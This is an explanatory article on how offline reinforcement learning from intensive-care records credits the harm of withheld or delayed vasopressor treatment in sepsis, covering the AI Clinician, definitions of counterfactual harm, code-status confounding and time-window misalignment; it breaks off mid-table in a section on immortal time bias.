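# Crediting the harm of withheld treatment in offline reinforcement learning from health records

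## Learning treatment policies for sepsis from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning methods learn a decision rule, called a policy, from recorded decisions and their outcomes, without trying new decisions on anyone. In medicine, the records come from hospitals, and the policy maps a patient's condition to a treatment. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) mentions HIV and epilepsy among the early applications. It uses sepsis as its main example because clinicians vary widely in how they treat it.

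Suppose a 70 kg man with pneumonia is in intensive care. His blood pressure drops and stays low after two litres of fluid, and for eight hours nobody starts a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. He dies four days after the drug is started. The table a researcher builds from his record has zeros in the vasopressor column for those eight hours and a death in the outcome column. It doesn't show whether the delay killed him or the infection would have killed him anyway. It also doesn't show whether the doctor on duty waited because the fluid seemed to be starting to work, and it would look the same if a nurse had started the drug during those hours and forgotten to chart it.

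### Sepsis, shock and the two treatments

*Sepsis Definitions* quotes the 2016 Sepsis-3 consensus, which defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. Researchers who work from records usually identify it by signs of a suspected infection (antibiotics plus a laboratory culture) and a SOFA score of at least 2. SOFA measures organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24, where higher is worse.

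Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis, with hospital mortality above 40% in some intensive-care populations. Under the working criteria in *Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock*, a patient who has had adequate fluid still needs a vasopressor to hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more, and has blood lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, above 2 mmol/L. A database shows only whether the patient got the vasopressor, not whether he needed it. A researcher who identified shock by vasopressor doses would therefore miss the man with pneumonia for his first eight hours.

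Intravenous fluids, mostly salt solutions, add volume to the circulation, but too much can collect in the tissues and damage organs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that vasopressors act almost at once. Excessive doses of these drugs can also do harm. Both treatments give antibiotics and the body time to fight the infection but do not treat it themselves, which is one reason their effect on survival is so hard to see.

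Doctors agree that shock is an emergency, but they agree much less about how much fluid to give and when to start a vasopressor. The current international guidelines, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, about 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, based on low-certainty evidence. They suggest giving fluid first and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, based on very low-certainty evidence, and allow both at once in unstable shock. For patients whose circulation is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg, they accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Their advice is firmer on the target blood pressure (65 mmHg, moderate certainty) and on using norepinephrine as the first vasopressor.

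Trials have not settled when to start vasopressors. *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, reports that ARISE FLUIDS enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland and found the same outcomes whether emergency departments started vasopressors early or gave fluid first. Both arms treated the low blood pressure, so the trial provides little evidence about patients left untreated for eight hours. Learning from hospital records is appealing because these questions remain open and hospitals already have records of many thousands of differing treatment decisions.

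### State, action, reward, policy, value

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes what has become the standard set-up. The researchers used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database from a Boston teaching hospital. Each patient has 47 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers divided every stay into four-hour windows and recorded the measurements and the fluid and vasopressor given in each. They also recorded whether the patient died within 90 days of admission to intensive care.

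The *state* is the summary of the patient at a decision. It could be the patient's whole history, but that is unwieldy, so researchers compress it, often by sorting patients' measurements into a fixed number of clusters and treating everyone in a cluster as alike. This step strongly affects the learned policy. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 clusters and then repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

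The *action* is the treatment in that window. Fluid and vasopressor each have five levels. The lowest is zero, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. This makes 25 actions, of which five contain no vasopressor and one contains neither drug. The eight hours that the man with pneumonia goes untreated span two windows, and the coding assigns him an action in both, just as it would if a doctor had ordered something. The actions do not include antibiotics or ventilation.

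The *reward* is the number that scores what follows. Here it is zero in every window until the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not. A *policy*, written π, gives an action for each state; the clinicians' policy is the pattern of decisions in the records. The *value* of a policy is the total reward to expect under it:

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward in window t, T is the last window, and the average E runs over the patient histories that the policy would produce. Suppose survival scores +100 and death −100, and ignore for now any discount for time. If 21% of patients die, as in this cohort, the value is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. A policy under which 15% died would have a value of 70.

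Offline, researchers have only the scores that followed from what clinicians did. They can't evaluate a policy by trying it on patients and averaging the scores.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied this scheme on a large scale in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in *Nature Medicine*, and their system became the model for later work. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) counted well over a dozen preprints that had used their sepsis dataset by March 2019.

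They built the system on 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions, with 48 variables per patient, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American intensive care units, in a database that Philips runs. Each patient contributed up to 72 hours of data, which in MIMIC-III ran from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped treatment because they judged them beyond help. To do this, they left out patients who had been on vasopressors, were off them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. If those patients had been included, many of the zero doses recorded shortly before a death would have reflected a decision that nothing more could help.

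The action grid was the 25-cell one, with these levels:

| Level | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose in the window (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The team first sorted all the windows into 750 clusters, which served as the states, and added two end states for death and discharge. For every state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state and turned the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among actions clinicians took fairly often. The reward at the end of the stay's data was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount of 0.99 per window, which makes a late death count almost as much as an early one.

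The last step was policy iteration. It starts from a random policy, computes how each action in each state would turn out if the policy governed everything afterwards, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes. In symbols, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + 0.99 · V(s′)],

where T is the estimated probability of moving to state s′, R(s′) the reward on arrival and V(s′) the value of being there. The final policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state. The team did all this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the model that scored best on a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence range for its value.

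Compared with the clinicians, the policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor. It would have had patients in the test database on a vasopressor 30% of the time, up from the actual 17%. When a clinician's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four. Taken at face value, the best-known result in the field already concerns withheld treatment, since it implies that patients were dying because doctors gave them too little vasopressor.

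Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the system's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the clinicians' choices. Their median estimates in the test database were 84.5 for the system and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to +100. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. They concluded that the system "could improve patient outcomes", but called for prospective trials. In Imperial College London's own news story, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote more boldly that the system could predict the best treatment strategy.

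In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. By then critics had disputed both the performance estimates and the recommendations. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method on a different selection of MIMIC-III patients and showed a case in which their version recommended no treatment through hours of low blood pressure. So the original policy seems to recommend more treatment than clinicians gave, while the rebuilt version sometimes recommends none. The harm of withholding treatment must be credited wrongly in at least one of them, and possibly in both.

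### Omission and commission

Patient safety researchers distinguish errors of commission, which are harmful actions, from errors of omission, which are harmful failures to act. A tenfold overdose of norepinephrine is an error of commission. The record shows the dose and the time, and very likely a jump in blood pressure straight afterwards, so a researcher designing a reward can penalise that entry. The man with pneumonia went 480 minutes without the drug, but the failure to treat him did not happen at any one minute. To penalise it, someone must first decide when the drug was due, which is not in the record.

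Attributing harm to an overdose, like attributing it to withheld treatment, requires a comparison with something that never happened, since the patient might have died on the right dose too. The difference is one of degree, because an overdose is at least an event from which to start the comparison.

Coding zero as an action gives it a value like any other dose, but this does less to solve the problem than one might hope. If patients in the test database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, they were off them the other 83%, nearly always because they didn't need them. Unless the state identifies the man as a patient in shock, his two zeros are identical to these harmless ones.

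The penalty for his death does not single out the untreated windows either. Suppose his 72 hours of data make 18 windows, he goes untreated in the seventh and eighth, and he receives the vasopressor from the ninth to the end. With a penalty of −100 at the last window and a discount of 0.99 per window, each untreated window receives about −90. The ten treated windows receive between −91 and −100, so on his record alone, treatment looks very slightly worse than no treatment.

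The method can detect the harm of withholding treatment only by comparing patients. Suppose 200 people pass through the same state. Of the 100 who get no vasopressor, 40 die, and of the 100 who get a low dose, 30 die. Leaving the discount aside, no dose scores 20 and the low dose scores 40, so the policy picks the low dose, and the gap between the scores reflects the harm of withholding. This comparison is sound only if the two groups were alike to begin with, and it requires untreated patients in the data. Jeter and colleagues studied only people who had received both fluids and vasopressors, to be sure that everyone needed treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that some of the hardest decisions in medicine are about whether and when to start a therapy at all, and on this point they seem right. A dataset of people who all eventually got the drug can still show delay, but it includes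 no one who went without the drug entirely.

Learning a policy from patients like the man with pneumonia, or judging one already learned from them, takes several steps, and a mistake at one step carries into the next. Researchers first have to define what he should have received and by when, which decides whether his zeros count as withheld treatment, delayed treatment or neither. They also have to put his blood pressures and doses in their true order, which four-hour windows can scramble. They then have to adjust for how sick he was compared with the people who got the drug promptly, and choose a reward for a death that came four days later. Once they have a policy, they should look at what it recommends for patients as ill as he was before using records made under the clinicians' policy to estimate how many it would save. The last step is to check the results against randomised trials,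 where chance decided who waited.

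## Deciding what counts as withheld or delayed treatment

Whether eight hours without a vasopressor harmed the man with pneumonia depends on what his doctors would otherwise have done. They could have started the drug at once, or two hours later, or after another litre of fluid. The answer can differ for each alternative, so a researcher has to choose which alternative to compare against before looking at outcomes.

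### The harm as a difference between two values

Take a patient in state s at the start of a window. The harm of withholding treatment is

H(s) = V(s, start now, then g) − V(s, no dose now, then g′),

where V is the value and g and g′ stand for what happens in later windows. It is easy to leave g′ unstated, and it can change the answer several times over.

The earlier example, with 30 deaths per 100 after a low dose and 40 per 100 after none, left open what happened to the untreated patients next. Suppose doctors planned to start the drug one window later for 50 of them, of whom 16 died, and never to start it for the other 50, of whom 24 died. If the two halves were alike at the outset, the same zero has three different harms (survival again scores +100 and death −100):

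| After no dose in this window | Deaths per 100 | Value | Harm compared with starting now (value 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in the next window | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Do what these doctors did | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Never start | 48 | 4 | 36 |

Never treating is nine times as harmful here as waiting one window and then treating. The AI Clinician's value for a zero dose is calculated on the assumption that the learned policy takes over in the next window. If that policy would then start the drug, the gap between the values of a zero dose and a low dose measures only the effect of a four-hour delay. That gap can be small even in a state where never treating patients would be disastrous.

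### Average harm and harm to one patient

H(s) is an average over all patients in state s. No record can show whether the delay killed this particular man, because he either got the drug in the seventh window or he didn't, and the record shows only the outcome that followed.

Even a perfect experiment might not show whether the drug would have saved a particular patient who died without it. Suppose patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, and 40% died without it and 30% with it. The drug might save 10 patients in every hundred and kill none, or save 40 and kill 30 who would have lived without it. The death rates would be the same in both cases. So when an untreated patient dies, the probability that the drug would have saved them is anywhere between 25% (10 of the 40 deaths) and 100%.

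Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, nevertheless define harm at the level of the individual. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, and count only the cases where the default would have been better:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

In this formula, a is the action taken, ā the default, x the patient's circumstances and y the actual outcome. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced, and U scores how good each outcome is for the patient. Benefit has the same formula with the two scores swapped. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its average score minus the default's.

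The argument for this definition uses two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% survive, so survival rates give no reason to choose between them. Doctors still prefer the first because it kills no one, while the second kills some patients, 10% of the total, who would have lived without it.

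Whether withholding treatment counts as harm depends on the default action it is compared with. If the default is "no treatment", withholding can never cause harm, because the action and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about the harm. In their examples, a doctor who omits a treatment that guidelines require harms the patient, because the default is to give it, while a bystander with no duty of care only fails to benefit him. An intensive-care doctor has a duty of care, so a sensible default for the man with pneumonia is prompt treatment.

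Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) raise the main objection in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. Nobody can observe a patient's outcome under both options, so a policy's counterfactual harm can't be checked against direct observation. They also argue that decision-makers who give such harm extra weight will, in general, let more people die. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients survive without a vasopressor and 70 survive with it, because the drug saves 15 and kills five. A rule gives one point per survivor and, with "no treatment" as the default, subtracts three extra points for each patient the drug kills. Treating everyone scores 70 − 15 = 55 and withholding the drug scores 60, so the rule withholds it and ten more people die. With treatment as the default, the rule instead penalizes withholding for each of the 15 patients the drug would have saved, so it treats everyone.

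Sarvet and Stensrud define harm using only group averages: a treatment choice harms a patient if people with the same known features do worse on average under it than under the alternative. They do not insist that everyone adopt this definition. In a later exchange with Mueller and Pearl, who defend counterfactual reasoning about harm, they argued that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings (*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, 2024). A critical paper also called *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out that with three or more treatments, pairwise comparisons by counterfactual harm can run in a circle, so that no treatment comes out best. The group definition avoids this problem, which matters for a grid of 25 actions.

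The group average seems the better choice for work with records, because it is the most that can be estimated from them, even under ideal conditions. The counterfactual definition is still useful because it requires researchers to name the default.

### What a recorded zero can mean

To estimate H(s), a researcher needs patients who could have received the drug at that moment but didn't. A zero in the vasopressor column doesn't guarantee that a patient meets both conditions.

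Most zero doses belong to patients who did not need the drug. Gottesman and colleagues found that, by one standard estimate, never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy they tested, including the clinicians'. The estimate relied on patients who had received neither treatment, and these patients were at lower risk to begin with. The remedy is to compare only time windows in which the drug was a realistic option, such as those in which blood pressure stays low after fluid.

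Sometimes the doctor considers the drug and decides it is too risky, perhaps because the patient has a dangerous heart rhythm or poor blood flow to the gut. This fully counts as withheld treatment and belongs in the comparison, as long as the record includes the factors behind the decision.

A zero can also mean that the drug has been ordered but not yet started. If a doctor orders norepinephrine at 15:20 and the infusion starts at 16:10, a window ending at 16:00 contains a zero. The doctor had decided to treat, but the patient went without the drug for 50 minutes. A study of doctors' decisions should use the time of the order, and a study of the drug's effect should use the time the infusion began. Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish intended treatment from treatment received for a related reason: patients whom doctors intend to treat usually differ in prognosis from other patients.

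Other zeros are wrong because the patient did get the drug, perhaps from an ambulance crew or an anaesthetist who charted it in a system that doesn't feed the database. Adjusting for severity can't fix this, because a treated patient is still in the untreated group. The researcher can search the notes for the missing dose or leave out the hours that the database doesn't cover.

### Limits on life support

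Zero doses are most likely to mislead when a patient's doctors and family have decided to limit life support. Staff may stop a vasopressor, or never start one, because they expect the patient to die whatever they do. The data then contain a zero dose followed soon by a death.

If the untreated group in the example also includes 20 such patients, and 19 of them die, deaths in that group rise from 40 in 100 to 59 in 120, or 49%. The apparent harm of withholding rises from 10 percentage points to 19, although nothing about the drug has changed. A policy trained on these records would learn to treat patients in that state more aggressively, partly because of deaths among people whose treatment had ended.

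Hospitals record these decisions as code status, an order specifying which life-saving measures staff should use. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments*, a study of records from Stanford University Hospital, lists four levels. Full code sets no limits, and partial code rules out particular measures such as intubation. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff do not attempt resuscitation if the heart and breathing stop. Comfort care means treating symptoms only.

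Patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should stay in the comparison, with code status as part of the state, unless their orders rule out the drug being studied, as comfort care orders normally do. *High Mortality in Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Patients with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders* covers 712 patients, 67 of whom had such an order on admission to intensive care. Ninety per cent of those 67 died there, but they received vasopressors more often than the other patients did, so their doctors were still treating the shock.

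Timing matters as much as the type of order. *Code status orders in patients admitted to the intensive care unit* reports that 86.4% of the COVID-19 patients who died had a change of code status within two days of death. If sepsis patients are similar, a researcher who excluded anyone with a late comfort-care order would lose most of the deaths, including deaths that an earlier delay had caused. Suppose the man with pneumonia moved to comfort care on his last day because his organs had failed. If the untreated hours caused that failure, the order is part of how the delay led to his death. The analysis must keep his seventh window, when he was full code, and exclude only the windows after the order.

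Deciding whether treatment was withheld requires the time of every code status order. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, a study at one Boston hospital, took both code status and order times from the hospital's order-entry system, so these data are available in at least some places. The study used only the last order before death, but a treatment comparison needs the order in force in each window. Even with every order time, researchers may miss when treatment limits began, because staff may informally agree to hold back treatment some hours before anyone signs an order.

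Without code-status data, researchers have to guess from the pattern of treatment whether doctors limited care on purpose, as Komorowski and colleagues did when they excluded patients who came off vasopressors shortly before dying. That rule misses patients whose doctors never started vasopressors. It also relies on a death that came after the decision, so it could exclude a patient whose doctors stopped the drug too early by mistake.

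### Delay as a rule for starting

A treatment is late only relative to some earlier start. Researchers can make the comparison explicit with two start rules, such as "start norepinephrine within one hour of mean arterial pressure falling below 65 mmHg" and "start within four hours". A patient who starts after 30 minutes complies with both, so the researcher must also specify when patients start within the four hours. One option is to assume they start when clinicians usually would. If the records are grouped into four-hour windows, the two rules are nearly impossible to tell apart.

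The trigger can also be the dose of another drug, as in "start vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min". If a patient's norepinephrine never reaches that dose, giving no vasopressin follows the rule, so the patient's recorded vasopressin doses of zero don't count as delay.

Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2019), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, developed a method for learning such rules from records. They assume that each patient starts treatment at most once and then stays on it. For a patient not yet on treatment, they estimate the value of starting now and the value of starting in the next window. The gain of a whole rule π over never treating is then

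V(π) − V(never) = E[Σ (V_now − V_next)],

where the sum runs from the window in which the rule says to start through to the last one, and the average E is over the courses patients would take if nobody treated them. The sum works because the steps join up: starting in window seven rather than eight, eight rather than nine, and so on until the end, when the alternative is no treatment at all. In the table above, the first step is worth 4 points, so the later steps must add up to 32.

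The procedure first fits models to predict the outcomes of starting treatment now and in the next window, and the probability of starting in each window. It then corrects the predicted outcomes using the actual outcomes of patients who started at those times, giving more weight to patients whose timing was unusual. Finally, it adds up the corrected differences between starting now and starting in the next window for each candidate rule (for example, "start when a weighted sum of these measurements passes a threshold") and picks the rule with the highest total. The corrected differences are the same for every rule, so researchers can compare many rules without refitting the models.

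Some patients die while waiting, and Nie and colleagues include a separate term for those deaths in the value of starting treatment at the next window. Suppose that 100 patients wait, three die before the next window, and 29 of the remaining 97 die after starting the drug. In total, 32 patients die, compared with 30 if all 100 had started at once. A researcher who looked only at the 97 would find a death rate of about 30% and wrongly conclude that waiting was harmless. This error is an example of immortal time bias.

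The method was tested only in two simulations. In the more medical one, patients with a tumour could start an invasive or a non-invasive treatment, and some died during the simulation. The method found better rules than plain reweighting of the records did, though a standard form of Q-learning became competitive in very large samples. Sepsis poses a further obstacle because doctors constantly adjust vasopressors and stop them when they can. Researchers would have to define the treatment as "start the drug, then manage the dose as usual".

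### Conditions for estimating the comparison from records

Nie and colleagues rely on three assumptions that are standard in work of this kind.

Each option must be defined precisely enough that a patient recorded under it has the outcome that option would have produced. This condition fails if "no vasopressor" includes people who got one in the ambulance, or if "vasopressor" covers both a trace dose and a very large one. The set of options also matters. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only about intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors as options, because the earlier policy could not distinguish a need for intubation from a need for treatment in general.

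There must also be no unmeasured common causes, which means the state has to include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, as it stood when the decision was made. This condition would fail if the doctor sensed that fluid was starting to work but nobody recorded it. That problem belongs with the adjustment for severity.

Overlap, the last of the three, means that patients of each kind sometimes got each option. It shrinks quickly over several windows. If doctors start the drug for 90% of untreated patients in the man's condition in every window, only 10% remain untreated after one window and 1% after two. Out of 1,000 such patients, only ten could provide evidence about the effect of an eight-hour wait. There is no overlap for patients on comfort care, because nobody starts the drug under that order.

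### A checklist for one patient

For the man with pneumonia, a researcher would need to settle the following.

1. When does the clock start? Here, at the start of the seventh window, with his pressure still low after two litres of fluid. A rule that waited for the full 30 mL/kg wouldn't start the clock yet, since two litres is only 28.6 mL/kg for a 70 kg man.
2. What are the two options? Starting norepinephrine in the seventh window, against starting it in the ninth, with usual care afterwards in both. On this comparison his treatment was delayed by eight hours. It would count as withheld for good only if the second option were "never start".
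3. Why are there zeros in windows seven and eight? The orders may show that a doctor had already asked for the drug, and the notes may mention a dose that nobody charted or a reason for waiting.
4. What was his code status in the seventh window? If he was full code, he stays in, whatever order came later.
5. What happens to patients like him who die in window seven or eight while waiting? Their deaths count against the late start.
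6. What made the doctor wait? If it was a response to fluid, the state should include the trend in blood pressure and urine output, not just the latest reading.
7. How many comparable patients started in the seventh window, and how many in the ninth? If either number is tiny, the records can't support the comparison, and the researcher should choose a shorter delay or a broader group.

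## Putting decisions and measurements in the right order in time

A doctor who starts norepinephrine at 13:00 can act only on what she knows by then. But once a researcher divides the record into four-hour windows, a blood pressure from 15:30 can end up in the same row as her decision, and the learning method will treat it as something she knew when she decided. The timing can be misleading even before the record is divided, because staff may chart an infusion 20 minutes after starting it, and a lactate result reaches the doctor well after a nurse draws the blood.

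### When the state contains the effect of the drug

Take a woman in septic shock whose doctor starts norepinephrine at 13:00.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00–13:00 | 55 | None |
| 13:00–14:00 | 70 | Running |
| 14:00–15:00 | 73 | Running |
| 15:00–16:00 | 74 | Running |
| Whole window | 68 (average) | Yes |

The patient got the vasopressor when her blood pressure was 55, and the drug raised it to 68. If the researcher takes both the state and the action from this window, the row describes a patient who got the drug at a pressure of 68, above the usual target of 65.

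Shengpu Tang, a computer scientist at Emory University, and three colleagues describe this error in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). A state that summarises a whole time window includes measurements taken up to the end of the window, but clinicians decide on treatment at the start of the window or partway through it. If that state is paired with that decision, it can include the treatment's effects.

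The error can hide the harm of withholding treatment. Suppose 200 patients have a pressure of about 55 at noon. Doctors give 100 of them the drug at 13:00, and 30 die. The other 100 don't get the drug, and 40 die. In 60 of the treated patients, the pressure responds and the window's average rises above 65. Of these 60, 12 die. The average stays low in the other 40 treated patients, and 18 of them die. If it also stays low in all the untreated patients, the low-pressure state now contains 40 treated patients with 45% mortality and 100 untreated patients with 40% mortality. Withholding the drug causes ten more deaths per 100 patients, but in this state it appears to prevent five. The 60 who responded are grouped in the adequate-pressure state with patients who never needed the drug. If 10% of those patients die, compared with 20% of the 60 who responded, the drug looks harmful there too.

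Averaging can also exaggerate the harm of withholding treatment. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 72, 72 and 70 for three hours and then collapses to 42 in the fourth. The average is 64 and the dose is zero, so the row looks as if a doctor left low blood pressure untreated, even though there was nothing to treat in the first three hours.

According to Emory University, 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that the team examined contained this mistake, including earlier work by Tang. In simulations based on real clinical data, policies trained on misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. That figure combines both errors, so the policies must have wrongly withheld treatment in a smaller share of states.

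The misaligned policies left simulated mortality unchanged, while correcting the error lowered it by "8-10%". Emory University does not specify whether these are percentage points. If 21% of patients died initially, as in the cohort that Gottesman and colleagues used, a fall of 8 to 10 points would bring mortality to between 11% and 13%, while a relative fall of 8% to 10% would bring it only to about 19%. These deaths are simulated, so they show how much harm the error can do in a model of sepsis, not how many patients a corrected policy would save.

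Testing on past records doesn't reveal the problem if those records have the same misalignment. A hospital using the policy would discover it at once, because the average pressure for noon to 16:00 isn't available at noon.

### Pairing each state with the next window's action

The correction is to take the action from the window after the one that supplies the state. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write it out formally. If window k runs from time t_k to t_(k+1), then

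state s_k uses measurements from t_k to t_(k+1), and action a_k uses treatments from t_(k+1) to t_(k+2).

For the woman in shock, the state now comes from measurements taken between 08:00 and noon. If her blood pressure averaged 57 over those hours, the row pairs a pressure of 57 with a vasopressor, which is close to what happened.

But suppose her blood pressure averaged 72 in the morning and dropped to 55 just after noon. The corrected row pairs a pressure of 72 with the vasopressor, so she again seems to have received the drug without needing it. Her next state has a pressure of 68, so the drug also seems to have lowered her blood pressure, although the drop came first and was the reason she was treated.

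Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a cut. Staff responded after a median of 14 minutes to a high reading and 8 minutes to a low one. In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so the corrected indexing put them in the wrong order. The share rose as the windows got longer.

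The correction is still worth making. A state taken from the previous window may be out of date, but it contains nothing from the future, and a policy used at the bedside would receive the same kind of state. The state still lacks some information about why the doctor acted, but shorter windows reduce that problem.

### What an average leaves out

Even with every row in the right order, averaging can bias the comparison. Two patients can both have an average blood pressure of 65 over four hours, one falling from 75 to 55 and the other rising from 55 to 75. A doctor is much more likely to treat the patient whose pressure is falling.

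Suppose there are 100 patients whose readings are falling and 100 whose readings are rising. The drug lowers mortality from 40% to 30% in the falling group and from 10% to 5% in the rising group. Doctors treat 80 of the falling patients and 20 of the rising ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 25 die (24 falling and one rising). Of the 100 untreated patients, 16 die (eight from each group). The drug helps both groups, but in a state defined by the average reading, it appears to raise mortality from 16% to 25%.

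Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, call this discretization bias and describe it as a form of confounding, because the average discards information that influenced the treatment. They simulated a fluctuating measurement, hid four in five of the readings at random, and made treatment more likely when recent readings were low. They then averaged the readings over windows of different lengths and tried to recover the treatment's effect. They gave the model every other parameter so that only the windows could bias the estimate.

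When treatment depended strongly on the readings, the two longest windows gave one component of the effect the wrong sign, while a model that used the exact times recovered the true effect. When treatment did not depend on the readings, every window length gave the right answer. Averaging over windows is therefore riskiest where doctors watch a measurement closely and act on it, as they do with blood pressure in shock. Adding the latest reading and the trend to the state should recover some of the information that averaging loses, though Schulam and Saria argue for keeping the original times.

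### One-hour and four-hour windows

Most researchers have used four-hour windows. Of 13 earlier sepsis papers that Sun and Tang list, ten used only that length, two used one-hour windows and one compared both.

Long windows are a particular problem for studying delay. With four-hour windows and a boundary at 16:00, a drug started at 12:05 gets the same code as one started at 15:55, so a dangerous wait of nearly four hours can be missed. A drug started at 16:05 is recorded a whole window later than one started at 15:55, so a ten-minute difference can look like four hours.

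*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) describes the trade-off in using shorter time windows. A one-hour state is closer to what the doctor knew when she made the decision, which improves the adjustment for severity. It also lets the policy respond sooner to a change. But with limited data, this flexibility makes the learned policy unstable. Moving from four-hour to one-hour windows raises the number of decisions in a 72-hour record from 18 to 72 without adding any patients to learn from.

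Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They scaled the fluid doses to the window length and tested each policy on data cut at all four lengths. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows performed best overall when they used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour, but the differences were small and the pattern changed under another training method. Shorter windows made the testing less precise. In the validation data, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision) reached more than 350 with eight-hour windows but only about 80 with one-hour windows.

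A simulated trial by Frost and colleagues gives stronger evidence against long windows, because they could run the finished policies. They used an established simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, in which the time between insulin decisions varied from ten minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions cut into two-hour and four-hour windows, with the corrected pairing of states and actions. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Standard evaluation on the windowed records had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved.

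The result shows that correcting the index alone isn't enough, but it may not carry over to norepinephrine in a hospital. It comes from an insulin simulator that set the decision times at random, whereas doctors check on a deteriorating patient more often. For questions about delayed vasopressors, one-hour windows seem the better default, since the delay being studied is often only one or two hours.

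Researchers can also drop fixed windows altogether. In a semi-Markov model, each row runs from one decision to the next, however long that takes, and the discount depends on the time elapsed. The value of an action is then the reward collected before the next decision plus

γ^Δt · V(s′),

where γ is the discount per hour, Δt the number of hours until the next decision and V(s′) the value of the state at that point. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) shows how to adapt existing algorithms in this way and applies them to doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Such models remain rare: 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had forced their data into regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

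Starting rows only at dose changes can miss withheld treatment. A record gives the time of every dose change, but nobody charts the moment when a doctor decides to keep waiting, so eight hours without a vasopressor may produce no row. The researcher would have to create decision points from something else, such as each new blood pressure reading below 65.

### Deaths before a late start

Sorting patients by when they started a drug can cause immortal time bias, because patients in the late group must have survived long enough to start it. Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025), in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*, explain that studies of severe infections are especially prone to this bias because so many deaths occur early.

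Imagine 1,000 patients in shock for whom the timing of the vasopressor makes no difference. Doctors start the drug at once in 500 and plan to start it at hour six in the other 500. In each group, 50 patients die before hour six and 90 die later, so true mortality is 28% under both plans. But the 50 who die while waiting never receive the drug, so the database records them as untreated.

| Group in the database | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
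|---|---|---|---|
| Started at once | 500 | 140 | 28% |
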